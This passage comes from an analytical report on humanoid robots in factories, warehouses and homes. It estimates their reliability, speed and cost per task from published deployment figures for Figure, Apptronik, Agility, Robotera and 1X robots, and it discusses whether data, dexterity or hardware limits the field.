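| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz | Sorting metal brackets | not published | not published | 96% | not published |
| Robotera, China Post, Shenzhen | Sorting parcels | from November 2025 | about 1,200 parcels an hour | not published | engineers on site, hours not published |
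| Figure 03, livestream | Sorting parcels | 200 hours | about 1,250 parcels an hour | not published | none, according to Figure |

Every row has at least one gap, most often in the last column. Simple arithmetic can fill some of the others.

### Car plants

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and bins and placed them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. A conventional robot arm then welded them. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots did this work in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

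Figure set three targets: a full cycle in 84 seconds, all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. It has not published the results, but the totals allow an estimate of speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds. The robots may have been slower than planned, or they may have spent much of the time waiting because the line needed a set of parts only every 150 seconds.

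The other two targets are hard to meet together. At 240 cycles per shift, a robot that just meets the 99% target still misplaces parts two or three times per shift. It can avoid interventions only if it corrects those mistakes itself. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, a list of deployments up to April 2026, reports that the robots achieved 99% accuracy, but Figure describes that number as a goal.

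The totals look sound. BMW Group confirmed the hours, parts and cars in February 2026, after Fortune had accused Figure of inflating the robots' role at the plant. BMW also said movements trained in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work faster than it had expected. But according to New Market Pitch, BMW declined to turn the pilot into a permanent installation.

Figure's newer robot, Figure 03, started a different job at Spartanburg in June 2026. It takes unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW Group (2026) announced the project without output figures. In August, Ulrich Wieland, BMW's logistics chief at the plant, said the robots are "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*).

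Mercedes-Benz is trying out much the same job with Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. Its control policy is Google DeepMind's newest VLA, introduced in November as the company's most capable in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). On working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, the robot picks metal brackets from a bulk bin and puts them in a sorted container. A separate reasoning model tracks the order while the VLA moves the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

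The robot succeeded in 96% of attempts, but its practical reliability depends on what counted as one attempt. If an attempt was a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time. If it was a whole container of ten, the robot was placing about 99.6% of the brackets correctly. The success rate is also less certain if it comes from few attempts. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be as low as 80%, while 960 successes in 1,000 would put it at 94% or higher. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the task or the pace of the line.

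Xiaomi published more detail about a much shorter trial. In March 2026 two of its humanoids fitted self-tapping nuts on the assembly line of its own car plant for three hours. They completed a cycle every 76 seconds and succeeded 90.2% of the time. If the success rate is per cycle, the robots made about 142 attempts and failed about 14 times.

At the same rate, the robots would fail about 37 times in an eight-hour shift, or once every 13 minutes. This estimate is based on few attempts, so the true number could be between about 22 and 60. A worker would have to find and refit each missing nut, probably before the car moved on, and so could hardly do another job elsewhere in the plant. To fail only once per shift, the robots, which Xiaomi's chief executive called "interns", would need a success rate of about 99.7%.

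### Moving totes and baskets

Agility's Digit has by far the most working hours. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, about 50 times as many as Figure 02 had at BMW. Agility hasn't said how many robots worked those hours, how many totes they moved or how often they needed help.

At a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx, Digit robots move totes from mobile robots to conveyors. Their total passed 100,000 totes in November 2025, after about 12 months of operation. That is about 400 per working day, which a single robot moving one tote a minute would finish in under seven hours. GXO may have had more than one Digit at the site.

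At the car-parts maker Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, Digit carries 25-pound baskets of bearing parts from a stamping press to a conveyor. Each trip takes about a minute, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, a newsletter's account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Digit works two four-hour shifts, recharging between them. If the minute includes the return, the robot can carry up to 480 baskets a day.

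The worker who used to carry the baskets moved to a better job in the plant. But according to New Market Pitch, an Agility contractor watched over the robot during its shifts. This supervision was reasonable for a first installation, but while it lasted, the robot saved little labour.

A customer's decision to use more Digits is stronger evidence that the robot is useful. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary tested three Digits for a year at the plant that makes the RAV4, where they unload totes from automated tugger trains. In February 2026 it signed a commercial agreement for seven. It did so after seeing a year of the robots' failures, including unpublished ones, though seven is a small number for a car plant.

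HMND 01, a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid, does similar work. It picked up, carried and put down totes in Siemens' logistics operations in Erlangen, Germany. Siemens reports that the robot met every target, including 60 totes an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%. Siemens sells the software that connected the robot to the factory, so it isn't a neutral customer.

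With a 90% success rate, the robot would need about 67 attempts to move 60 totes an hour, and nearly seven would fail. If a person had to deal with each failure, they would be interrupted about every nine minutes. Humanoid also reported more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomy. At that pace, the robot would move 30 totes in 30 minutes, and with a 90% success rate it would do so without a failure only about 4% of the time. So its real success rate was probably well above 90%, or it fixed some of its own mistakes, or the 30 minutes were its best stretch.

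### Sorting parcels

虎嗅网's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a robot learning a job on site. It describes robots from the Beijing company Robotera at a China Post centre in Shenzhen, where they pick parcels from a heap one at a time and put them on the next conveyor.

In Robotera's own tests in Beijing, a robot handled about 600 parcels an hour. When the company brought its robots to a parcel centre in Shenzhen in November 2025, the rate dropped to about 100. The centre was dim at night and full of reflections, and its parcels included soft bags and odd shapes that weren't in the tests. The robots also lost their connection or stopped. Engineers collected data and retrained the policy by day, then watched the robots from seven in the evening until two in the morning. The rate rose to about 900 by March and about 1,200 by the end of May.

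The initial drop in speed is a good reason to distrust speeds measured in a company's own laboratory. The recovery is just as important, because the robots reached the speed of a skilled worker in only half a year. By then Robotera had more than 100 robots in over ten logistics centres. It has not published its prices, the robots' downtime, the number of interventions or the engineers' hours, so outsiders cannot tell how much human work went into each parcel.

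In Figure's May 2026 livestream, robots sorted parcels at nearly the same speed. According to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, the company planned an eight-hour run and extended it when nothing went wrong on the first day. Noqta (2026) reports that three Figure 03 robots, taking turns, handled about 249,560 parcels in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds.

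The setting was much easier than a depot. An investor quoted by Humanoid.guide said that the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same packages. The robots therefore never faced a fresh delivery of unfamiliar shapes, the problem that slowed Robotera's robots to a sixth of their laboratory speed. The livestream is good evidence that the hardware and software can run for days if the robots take turns, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because Figure counted the parcels its robots handled, not the ones they placed correctly.

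### Robots without output figures

Several of the best-known humanoids have no published record of output. New Market Pitch left Tesla's Optimus off its list because Tesla had said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that its current robots were collecting data and not yet doing productive work. Tesla has since cleared part of a California car factory to build Optimus, but that is evidence of its production plans rather than of what the robots can do.

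Boston Dynamics' Atlas handled parts at Hyundai's plant in Georgia in January 2026. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, expects to use it on a large scale in 2027 and 2028. Neither company has said how fast the robot works.

By late 2025, the Chinese company UBTech had begun delivering several hundred Walker S2 humanoids to customers including BYD, Geely and Foxconn. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that UBTech's robots have worked on the order of ten thousand hours in total. UBTech acknowledges that the Walker S2 works at about half the efficiency of a person. AgiBot, also Chinese, announced an eight-hour run on a production line in April 2026 and a six-day livestream by a group of robots in June.

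### What the working robots have in common

According to New Market Pitch, each humanoid in paid work up to April 2026 did one narrow job at its site. Digit moves totes at GXO and unloads them at Toyota, but it does not switch to another task, such as sweeping the floor, when the totes run out.

Robots in factories and warehouses also handle familiar objects. Every tote has the same handles, and a car plant uses thousands of identical brackets. In laboratory tests, Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked up pastries with tongs in every attempt but folded trousers in only 40%. After a few weeks of practice on Mercedes' brackets, its success rate reached 96%.

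Engineers also prepare the workplace. Agility maps each site before a Digit starts work and specifies the pickup point, drop-off point and type of object. BMW chose its body shop for the Figure 02 trial because the shop was already highly automated, transport robots brought in nearly all the material, and the staff were used to new machines. New Market Pitch reports that every documented American deployment kept people out of the robot's way, and that every robot in a factory had a human supervisor on site.

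This resembles the preparation around a welding arm but is less strict. Figure 02 could take parts from racks and bins, and Apollo 2 picks brackets out of a jumble. Robots like these can take over some of the handling that people still do between conventional machines. Not all of this work requires a human shape. HMND 01 has wheels, as does AEON, the robot that BMW is testing in battery assembly in Leipzig. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, said that hands are useful in factories but "it's not clear that legs are".

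Some robots moved from laboratory to workplace more easily than others, probably in large part because their work was less varied. BMW's move went faster than expected and Apollo 2 lost little performance at Mercedes, while Robotera's robots lost five-sixths of their speed. Car plants have good lighting and identical parts, but a parcel centre receives whatever people post.

### How fast they are against people

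Robots now sort parcels about as fast as people. In a ten-hour contest that Figure staged before its livestream, an intern sorted 12,924 parcels and the robot 12,732, a difference of 1.5%, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. In Shenzhen, people average just over 1,000 parcels an hour, and the best sort about 1,200, the same as the robots.

Robots are slower at other jobs. UBTech's robots work at half human speed. BMW's logistics chief said Figure 03, the model that nearly beat the intern at sorting parcels, is slower than people, but gave no number. Sorting parcels at a conveyor means standing still and repeating one short movement thousands of times, while at BMW the robot has to find the right part among many, walk with it and move a trolley around.

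Robots can make up for slowness by working longer, but they need time to charge, and Figure 03's battery lasts about four hours. In the livestream, robots sorted about 30,000 parcels a day at a single position, more than twice the intern's ten-hour total. Three robots shared that position, so each sorted about 10,000 a day, fewer than the intern. If two robots could have kept up the rotation, each would have sorted about 15,000.

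How fast a robot needs to be depends on the machines around it. The nut-fitting robots had to keep pace with a moving assembly line, so a slower cycle would have delayed every car behind them. Digit has more time to spare at Schaeffler because the washer it loads is slower than the robot. A published speed is therefore most useful alongside the pace the site requires and the pace of a person at the same station.

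### What a complete public record would contain

By September 2026, according to 虎嗅网, no company had published a robot's cost, working hours, completed tasks, downtime, interventions and savings for one real project. A useful record could be short. Suppose a warehouse released these figures for one robot over one week:

- 100 scheduled hours, of which the robot was running for 92 and doing useful work for 84
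- 5,000 totes delivered correctly, and 40 failures
- 25 interventions, which took people 75 minutes in total

From these figures, a reader could calculate that the robot moved 54 totes an hour, averaged three hours and 41 minutes between interventions, and had a utilisation of 84%. It needed about 49 seconds of human help per hour of running. With the cost of the robot and its upkeep, the reader could also compare it with a human worker.

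For such numbers to be meaningful, the company would have to define success and say whether it is measured per part, per container or per shift. It would have to say who checks the work, because a robot can miss its own mistakes. It would also have to count the time of remote helpers, supervisors and visiting engineers as human help, because the robots probably depended heavily on the engineers in the early months at Shenzhen. Finally, it would have to give the dates of software updates to show how long each version had run.

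The record would also have to cover every week from the robot's arrival. If Robotera had published only its end-of-May figures, a customer planning a similar project would not know to expect half a year of slower work first.

Kim and colleagues' account of the motor-wiring station comes closest to this standard, but it covers only about five hours. Agility's customers have used Digit robots for thousands of hours, so they probably already have most of the data needed for a much longer record.

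## Cost per task compared with human labour

No customer has published its cost per part or parcel for a general-purpose robot. The calculation is fairly simple, though, and the papers Agility filed for its stock market listing in November 2026 contain most of the numbers needed to estimate this cost for its Digit 5 robot.

### From hourly cost to cost per task

An employer pays for a robot by the month or year but needs finished tasks. This formula converts one into the other:

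cost per good task = hourly cost / good tasks per hour + failures per good task × cost of a failure

The hourly cost is the purchase price spread over the robot's working hours, plus maintenance, software, energy and supervision.

Agility gave its prices in an S-4, a form filed with the US securities regulator before a merger. Crowe reports that a buyer would pay about $200,000 for a Digit 5, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes that the robot lasts five years and, according to 虎嗅网, that it works about 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours in total.

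Suppose the robot moves totes in a warehouse and draws 500 watts on average, electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a worker helps the robot for two minutes every hour. Agility puts the full cost of a worker, including taxes and benefits, at $30.50 an hour.

| Part of the hourly cost | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and deployment | $220,000 / 31,000 hours | $7.10 |
| Software and maintenance | $180,000 / 31,000 hours | $5.81 |
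| Energy | 0.5 kWh × $0.15 | $0.08 |
| Supervision | 2 minutes × $30.50 an hour | $1.02 |
| Total | | $14.01 |

Energy hardly matters. Even if electricity cost three times as much, the total would rise by only 15 cents.

Agility claims about 98% accuracy "while on-task" for its Digit robots at GXO's warehouse, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). If a Digit attempts one tote a minute and 98% of attempts succeed, it moves 58.8 totes an hour correctly, at 24 cents each. A worker who moves 60 an hour costs 51 cents per tote.

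The robot also fails once for every 49 totes it moves correctly. If a failure costs $5, perhaps because someone has to pick up and check the spilled contents, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each good tote. At 34 cents a tote, the robot is still cheaper than human labour, but it becomes more expensive if a failure costs more than about $13. At 99.9% success, the break-even cost of a failure rises to about $270. A robot could therefore save money moving T-shirts but lose money moving glass jars, because a dropped jar costs more.

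People also drop things, so a fair comparison adds the cost of their mistakes to the 51 cents. It also counts each minute of human help only once, either as supervision or as part of the cost of a failure.

The weakest number in this example is the tote a minute because, as Nexithon Technologies notes, nobody publishes the real rate.

### How many hours a week

A purchased Digit 5 costs $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year before energy and supervision. The employer pays this even when the robot is idle, so the hourly cost depends heavily on how many hours it works. The robot costs $40 an hour on one shift of 2,000 hours a year, and about $13 an hour at Agility's figure of 31,000 hours over five years. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich (2026) calculates that the robot becomes cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker only above about 2,700 hours a year, or one and a third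 shifts a day, five days a week.

That threshold depends on the wage. *Agility Robotics*, by the investor Sankar (2026), starts from federal data showing a median wage of $18.38 an hour for people who move materials by hand. Payroll tax and benefits, or a staffing agency's markup, raise that to $24 to $28. Against a $26 worker, a purchased Digit 5 would need to work nearly 3,100 hours a year to break even.

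Agility also rents out the robot, an arrangement called robots-as-a-service. The customer pays $8,500 a month, which includes software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Over five years that comes to $535,000, a third more than buying. Sankar estimates that a rented Digit costs about $49 an hour on a single shift, and the same per hour as a warehouse worker if it runs roughly 330 hours a month, or two shifts.

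Renting looks better if the robot doesn't last five years. Over three years, a renter pays $331,000 and a buyer $328,000, and the renter can then return the robot. A shorter life is a realistic risk, since Figure was scrapping its Figure 02 robots about two years after introducing them. Sankar also points out that in 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off its equipment, which is mostly robots at customers' sites, and takes this as a sign that older Digits were leaving the books in under five years.

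The 120-hour week is also hard to reach. Digit 4 cannot do it, because charging limits it to 16 hours a day, or 112 hours in a seven-day week. Digit 5 would reach 120 hours by meeting its 20-hour daily target six days a week, but the customer must have that much work. A warehouse that runs three shifts from Monday to Friday is open for 120 hours, and charging limits the robot to at most 109 of them. Many warehouses run fewer shifts, and Sankar notes that demand is seasonal, so a site that needs two shifts in December may need only one in February.

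### The 1.1-year payback

Agility told investors that a customer would recover the initial investment in about 1.1 years. According to 虎嗅网, the company assumed that a robot works 120 hours a week and replaces $30.50 of labour every hour, which saves about $190,000 in the first year. Dividing the $200,000 initial investment by that saving gives a little under 1.1 years.

The calculation leaves out deployment costs and the yearly fee for software and maintenance. With both included, the customer has to recover $220,000 and saves about $154,000 a year, so payback takes 1.4 years, which would still be a very good investment.

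The robot would be a bad investment on one shift. It would replace $61,000 of labour a year and cost $36,000 to keep running, saving the customer $25,000 a year. At that rate the customer would need almost nine years to recover the $220,000, but Agility expects the robot to last only five.

Agility also assumes that labour costs rise by 5% a year, which accounts for about $100,000 of its projected five-year saving of $670,000. The saving depends far more on the assumed working hours. No Digit has yet worked close to 31,000 hours, and the robots at all nine customer sites had worked 65,000 hours in total.

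### Slow robots and watchful people

The comparison so far assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. If it doesn't, the useful measure is the cost of a human-equivalent hour, meaning the robot time needed to produce what a person produces in one hour. A robot working at half human speed needs two hours, so the cost doubles.

The table changes one or two of Agility's assumptions at a time. A helper costs $30.50 for every hour the robot works, and labour costs stay constant.

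| Assumptions | Cost of a human-equivalent hour | Years to recover $220,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agility's (120 hours a week, human speed, no helper) | $13 | 1.4 |
| Two shifts, 4,000 hours a year | $20 | 2.6 |
| One shift, 2,000 hours a year | $40 | 8.8 |
| Half human speed | $26 | 3.7 |
| One helper for ten robots | $16 | 1.6 |
| One helper for each robot | $43 | never |
| Robot lasts three years | $18 | 1.4 |
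| Half human speed and one helper for ten robots | $32 | 5.5 |

A robot working at half speed still costs less per task than a $30.50 worker, and so does a robot that shares a helper with nine others. A robot that works at half speed and also shares a helper costs slightly more than the worker and doesn't pay for itself within five years. Robots in published pilots often have several such limitations at once.

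A purchased Digit 5 working at a third of human speed has to run nearly 7,900 hours a year, or 21.6 hours every day, to match a worker who costs $30.50 an hour. Charging alone limits it to 21.8 hours a day, so at this price a robot much slower than a third of human speed can't compete on cost however long it works. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are three to ten times slower than people, and nearly all of that range would be too slow.

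If each robot needs its own supervisor, the employer pays a full wage for every hour of robot work, so even a free robot would save nothing. Agility's contractor at Schaeffler was in roughly that position during the first installation. Once one person can look after ten robots, supervision costs about $3 per robot-hour and affects the cost per task less than speed or the length of the working week does.

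The calculation also assumes that the employer actually saves the labour. If a robot does 80% of a job and the worker has to stay for the other 20%, the employer saves nothing unless that worker can do something useful in the spare time. At Schaeffler the worker moved to another job in the plant, which is about the best outcome for labour savings, but a small warehouse may have no such job.

### What customers have paid so far

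Sankar found one actual sale in Agility's filing, in which an investor in the company ordered five robots for $1,050,000. That is $210,000 each, close to the planned price. Because the buyer part-owned Agility, the sale is weaker evidence of real prices than an ordinary one.

In 2025, Agility had net sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140 million. Nearly two thirds of the sales came from customers with ties to the company. Nexithon Technologies reports that in the first half of 2026, Agility's revenue was $174,362 and it sold no robots. If all of that revenue had been rent at $8,500 a month per robot, it would have covered between three and four robots for those six months. Agility had Digits at nine customer sites, so most of the robots can't have been rented at the full rate. Some were on trial, and all were older generations than the robot the $8,500 rate is meant for.

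Nexithon Technologies found three Digit robots listed for GXO in Agility's October slides. At $8,500 a month each, they cost $306,000 a year. If the Digits at GXO's warehouse in Georgia took 12 months to move their 100,000 totes, a rough estimate is $3 per tote. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) counts about 17 months from the start of operations, which would raise the cost to more than $4. A worker who costs $30 an hour would match the lower figure by moving only ten totes an hour.

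This is a crude estimate because GXO's real price isn't public and there may not have been three robots on site throughout. The robots may also have spent much of their time waiting for totes, though waiting costs money too.

钛媒体 estimates that Digit costs two to seven times as much as a person for the same work, assuming that the robot's output per hour is between a fifth and a fifteenth of a person's. The range therefore depends on a guess about speed that nobody outside the companies can check. 钛媒体 also estimates that a Digit does useful work for about 15% of the hours in a year, with a range from 8% to 27%, assuming three to five robots at each site for one to two years. At 15%, a robot that costs $80,000 a year would cost $61 per hour of useful work, even at full human speed. The 15% figure is low partly because customers testing a robot have no reason to run it around the clock.

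In August 2026 GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said that the company had run 45 pilots of humanoid robots, had not yet achieved a return on investment and was probably "a couple of years away from that" (FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO’s fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M*). GXO still agreed in October to put Digits into two more warehouses, and in November it signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots. 钛媒体 suggests that GXO is paying to gain experience before the robots become good enough. If so, its orders are evidence of what it expects from the robots, not of present savings.

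In Agility's largest order, one customer has committed to 1,000 Digit 5 robots for three years at a total of more than $300 million. That is about $100,000 per robot per year, close to the list price. According to 钛媒体, the customer is a related party and receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares, as the robots go to work. Each new use case releases another batch of robots, and the two sides have to agree a throughput target for each one. The contract is good evidence that $100,000 a year is acceptable for a robot that meets its targets, but not that Digit 5 will meet them.

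### Could the price fall?

According to Sankar, the materials for a Digit 5 cost about $150,000 at launch. Agility also spends about $15,000 to install each robot and $15,000 a year to service it, so a robot costs the company $240,000 over five years.

Over a three-year contract, Agility would collect about $300,000 in rent for a robot and spend about $210,000 on it, so the rent covers the direct costs even if the customer then returns the robot. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, sees a mismatch between the $100,000 annual rent and the $125,000 of materials in the robot's predecessor, but this compares one year of rent with the cost of a machine that should last several years.

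The rent also has to cover research and administration, which 钛媒体 gives as $175 million in Agility's model for 2026. Each rented robot contributes about $59,000 a year towards that, so Agility would need to rent out roughly 3,000 to cover it. It hopes to have about 800 Digit 5s deployed in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030.

Agility expects materials to cost $75,000 per robot once it builds 1,000 a year, and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. A robot with $30,000 of materials would cost the company $120,000 over five years, or $12 an hour on a single shift. At that cost, even a robot working at half human speed would do the same work for less than a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, without needing a night shift.

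But under Agility's forecasts, customers don't get this saving. Agility expects its gross margin on a rented robot to rise from about 50% to about 75% as it grows, which requires the rent to stay near $8,500. Customers would benefit if rivals forced the price down. Black notes that Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. The United States has restricted imports of Chinese robots, so American customers may see less of that competition.

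### Why other estimates run from $2 to over $35

Minevich lists three hourly costs for a robot: $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial deployments. The figures differ in which costs they include and which year's robot they describe.

The $2 figure covers energy, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but not the purchase of the robot. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects a price of only $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. Adding a $30,000 purchase would raise the cost by about $1 an hour if the robot worked 31,000 hours, or $3 an hour if it worked 10,000. The figure is low much more because of the projected price than because it omits the purchase. Digit 5 costs about seven to ten times the projected price.

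Roland Berger also reports that advanced robotic hands now last less than a year in heavy use. If a pair costs $5,000 to replace, new hands every year would add $2.50 an hour on one shift, more than the firm's $2 figure for the robot's entire running cost. Reaching $2 would therefore require hands that last much longer or cost much less than today's, as well as a cheap robot.

JPMorgan's estimate of $10 to $12 an hour is closer to a full cost, but the bank also estimates that it currently takes two humanoids to match one worker. Matching an hour of human work then costs $20 to $24, slightly less than the $24 to $28 that Sankar gives for a warehouse worker, and a few more stoppages could eliminate the difference.

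The figures above $35 come from early installations where robots worked few hours and needed a lot of human help. They are not surprising, since Agility's own prices work out to $40 an hour on one shift. The schedule alone can make a large difference. In Minevich's example, buying a $90,000 industrial robot adds $9 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year for five years, and $18 if it works 1,000.

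A buyer comparing quotes should ask which year's price each estimate uses, how many hours it assumes, and how much a person produces in the same time.

### Competition from simpler machines

A robot can be cheaper than a worker and still be a poor purchase, because a simpler machine may do the job for less. Roland Berger notes that driverless vehicles can already carry boxes between storage areas and robot arms with cameras can already do much of the simple picking. The firm expects manufacturers to use humanoids for such jobs mainly to learn about the technology. In a rough estimate of cost per tote by the blog Live in the Future, a humanoid starts to compete with warehouse workers when wages are high but never competes with a purpose-built picking robot made by Brightpick.

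GXO expects to deploy around 20,000 robots of all kinds across its network in 2026, according to FreightWaves, and only a handful of them are Agility's Digit humanoids. Amazon, an early investor in Agility, has run several pilots of Digit, but 钛媒体 reports that Amazon no longer appears among Agility's active customers. An Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that the company looked forward to working with Amazon again once Digit 5 was available. 钛媒体 argues that Amazon has already rebuilt its warehouses around other machines, leaving less work for humanoids.

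A general-purpose robot should compare better with specialised machines where no single task fills a day. Suppose a workshop needs four hours each of machine loading, moving boxes and packing every day. Three specialised machines at $40,000 a year each would cost $120,000 and stand idle for most of the day. One robot that could do all three jobs for $80,000 a year would be cheaper. If it could do only one of them, it would work four hours a day and cost about $80 an hour on a five-day week, twice as much as the specialised machine.

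Versatility is supposed to pay for itself by keeping the robot busy all day. Humanoids in paid work have so far mostly done one narrow job at each site, so customers have been paying for flexibility they couldn't yet use. The Chinese company Aitu sells more specialised robots for sewing work. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimated payback period of 18 months for them, about the same as Agility projects for Digit 5 with deployment and service included.

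### What a home robot has to replace

Home robots are much cheaper. 1X sells NEO for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month. Renting costs as much as buying after about 40 months, not counting any repairs the owner has to pay for.

A rented NEO has to replace about 17 hours of help a month, or one four-hour visit a week, to save money for a family that pays $30 an hour for cleaning. Tau charged the same rate for its remotely steered housekeeper. Housekeeping cleaners in the United States earn a median of roughly $17 an hour, and a family that hired someone at that rate would need NEO to replace 29 hours a month. Households that hire through an agency usually pay more because the price also covers travel, insurance and the agency's share.

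The robot's slowness hardly matters here. If it takes four times as long as a person, it can do 17 hours' worth of human cleaning a month by working a little over two hours a day. At ten times as long, it needs only five and a half hours a day. The robot would be idle most of the time, but the rent is low enough for the household to tolerate that. A warehouse paying $8,500 a month for Digit can't accept so much idle time.

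Most households don't pay a cleaner, though, so for them NEO replaces unpaid time and its $499 a month is an added expense. Respondents to the American Time Use Survey average roughly half an hour a day on cleaning, laundry and similar housework, or about 30 hours a month for two adults. If NEO did all of it, the couple would pay nearly $17 for each hour saved, or $50 if it did only a third. Some people would pay that to avoid housework and others wouldn't, so there is no single break-even point as there is in a warehouse.

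People who can't do their own chores because of age or disability often have to pay somebody, so the 17 hours apply to them directly. They may also find it hardest to free a stuck robot, and a visiting carer does many things besides cleaning.

Failures raise the break-even point considerably. Suppose a typical chore takes a person 15 minutes, worth $7.50 at $30 an hour. When the robot succeeds, the household saves $7.50. When it fails, someone still has to do the chore and spend another five minutes, worth $2.50, putting things right.

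| Success rate | Average saving per chore | Chores a day to cover $499 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.50 | 2.2 |
| 95% | $7.00 | 2.4 |
| 56% | $3.10 | 5.4 |

Figure's Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, so a robot with that success rate would need to attempt more than five chores a day. Raising the success rate from 95% to 100% would be worth little money unless the failures included breakages, because a single ruined carpet or broken laptop could cost more than several months' rent.

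Paying remote operators makes it even harder for 1X to profit. If a chore takes three times as long by remote control as by hand, replacing 17 hours of cleaning a month takes about 50 hours of an operator's time. Even at $10 an hour, that would use up the whole $499 monthly fee and leave nothing for the robot. 1X can afford to steer NEO through an occasional new chore and learn from the recording, but not to do most of the housework that way. The fee is viable only if NEO soon does nearly everything by itself.

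Simpler machines compete more strongly with general-purpose robots at home than in a warehouse. A $700 dishwasher that lasts ten years costs about $6 a month before water and electricity. A robot vacuum costs about as much. Together they leave less housework for NEO to do.

A fixed pair of arms could also fold laundry for less, especially if many households shared it. A family that used NEO only to fold 17 loads a month would pay $29 a load. A robot in a shop that folded one load an hour for 20 hours a day would fold 600 loads a month. Even if the robot and its remote helpers cost $3,000 a month, each load would cost $5, although somebody would have to carry the clothes there and back. Weave's laundromat robots already work this way. They have a steady supply of clothes and do not need legs.

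NEO can avoid that comparison only by doing many chores. Laundry, tidying, dishes and beds might add up to 17 hours a month, but any one of them would usually take far less. A cheaper robot would have to do less work to justify its price. Roland Berger expects entry-level humanoids to cost $8,000 to $10,000 by 2035. Over five years, a $10,000 robot would cost about $170 a month before repairs, which is less than the price of six hours of help at $30 an hour. But the firm expects those models to handle only a limited range of simple tasks, so owners may struggle to find even six hours of useful work a month for them.

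## Data, dexterity, hardware or reliability as the limiting factor

A robot can cost too much per task because it is slow, clumsy, fragile or badly trained, and roboticists disagree about which of these holds the field back. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes how six of them argued in Atlanta in May 2025 over whether data would "solve" robotics. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who moderated, thinks it eventually will but is unsure when.

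### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no similar stock of robot recordings existed. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings at the time contained about one year of data, and many robots and operators had spent most of a year making it. At that pace, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

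Goldberg distrusts simulation and online video as sources of robot training data. Simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Online video is two-dimensional, so it is hard to recover exactly how the fingers moved. The objection to simulators has held up well. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes a 2026 comparison of three physics simulators with real measurements. None was accurate in all cases, and the errors were largest for sudden contact, fast-moving cloth and soft objects.

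Goldberg would instead put robots to work on narrow jobs, use conventional engineering to make them dependable, and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. If the 7,000 Digits that Agility hopes to have at work in 2030 each recorded 20 hours a day, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years, though most of the recordings would show totes.

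Other companies are relying on videos people film of their own hands at work, a source Goldberg's estimate leaves out. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of such video, about 170 years of waking life, and wants ten million. Figure's Index collection would take 48 years to reach Goldberg's total if it kept growing at 35 minutes of video per second, or about five years if that rate doubled every year.

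This footage is also better than the online video Goldberg had in mind. NVIDIA's recordings track the head and hands continuously, which makes it feasible to convert a person's movement into a robot's (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). But they don't record joint forces or touch.

The evidence so far suggests that an hour of human video is at least as useful for training robots as an hour of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) compared models pretrained on equal hours of each and then given the same further training on the robot. The models pretrained on human video did better, especially in unfamiliar conditions, but the comparison stopped at 5,000 hours and covered one family of models. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) adds that the variety of the video matters as well as its length.

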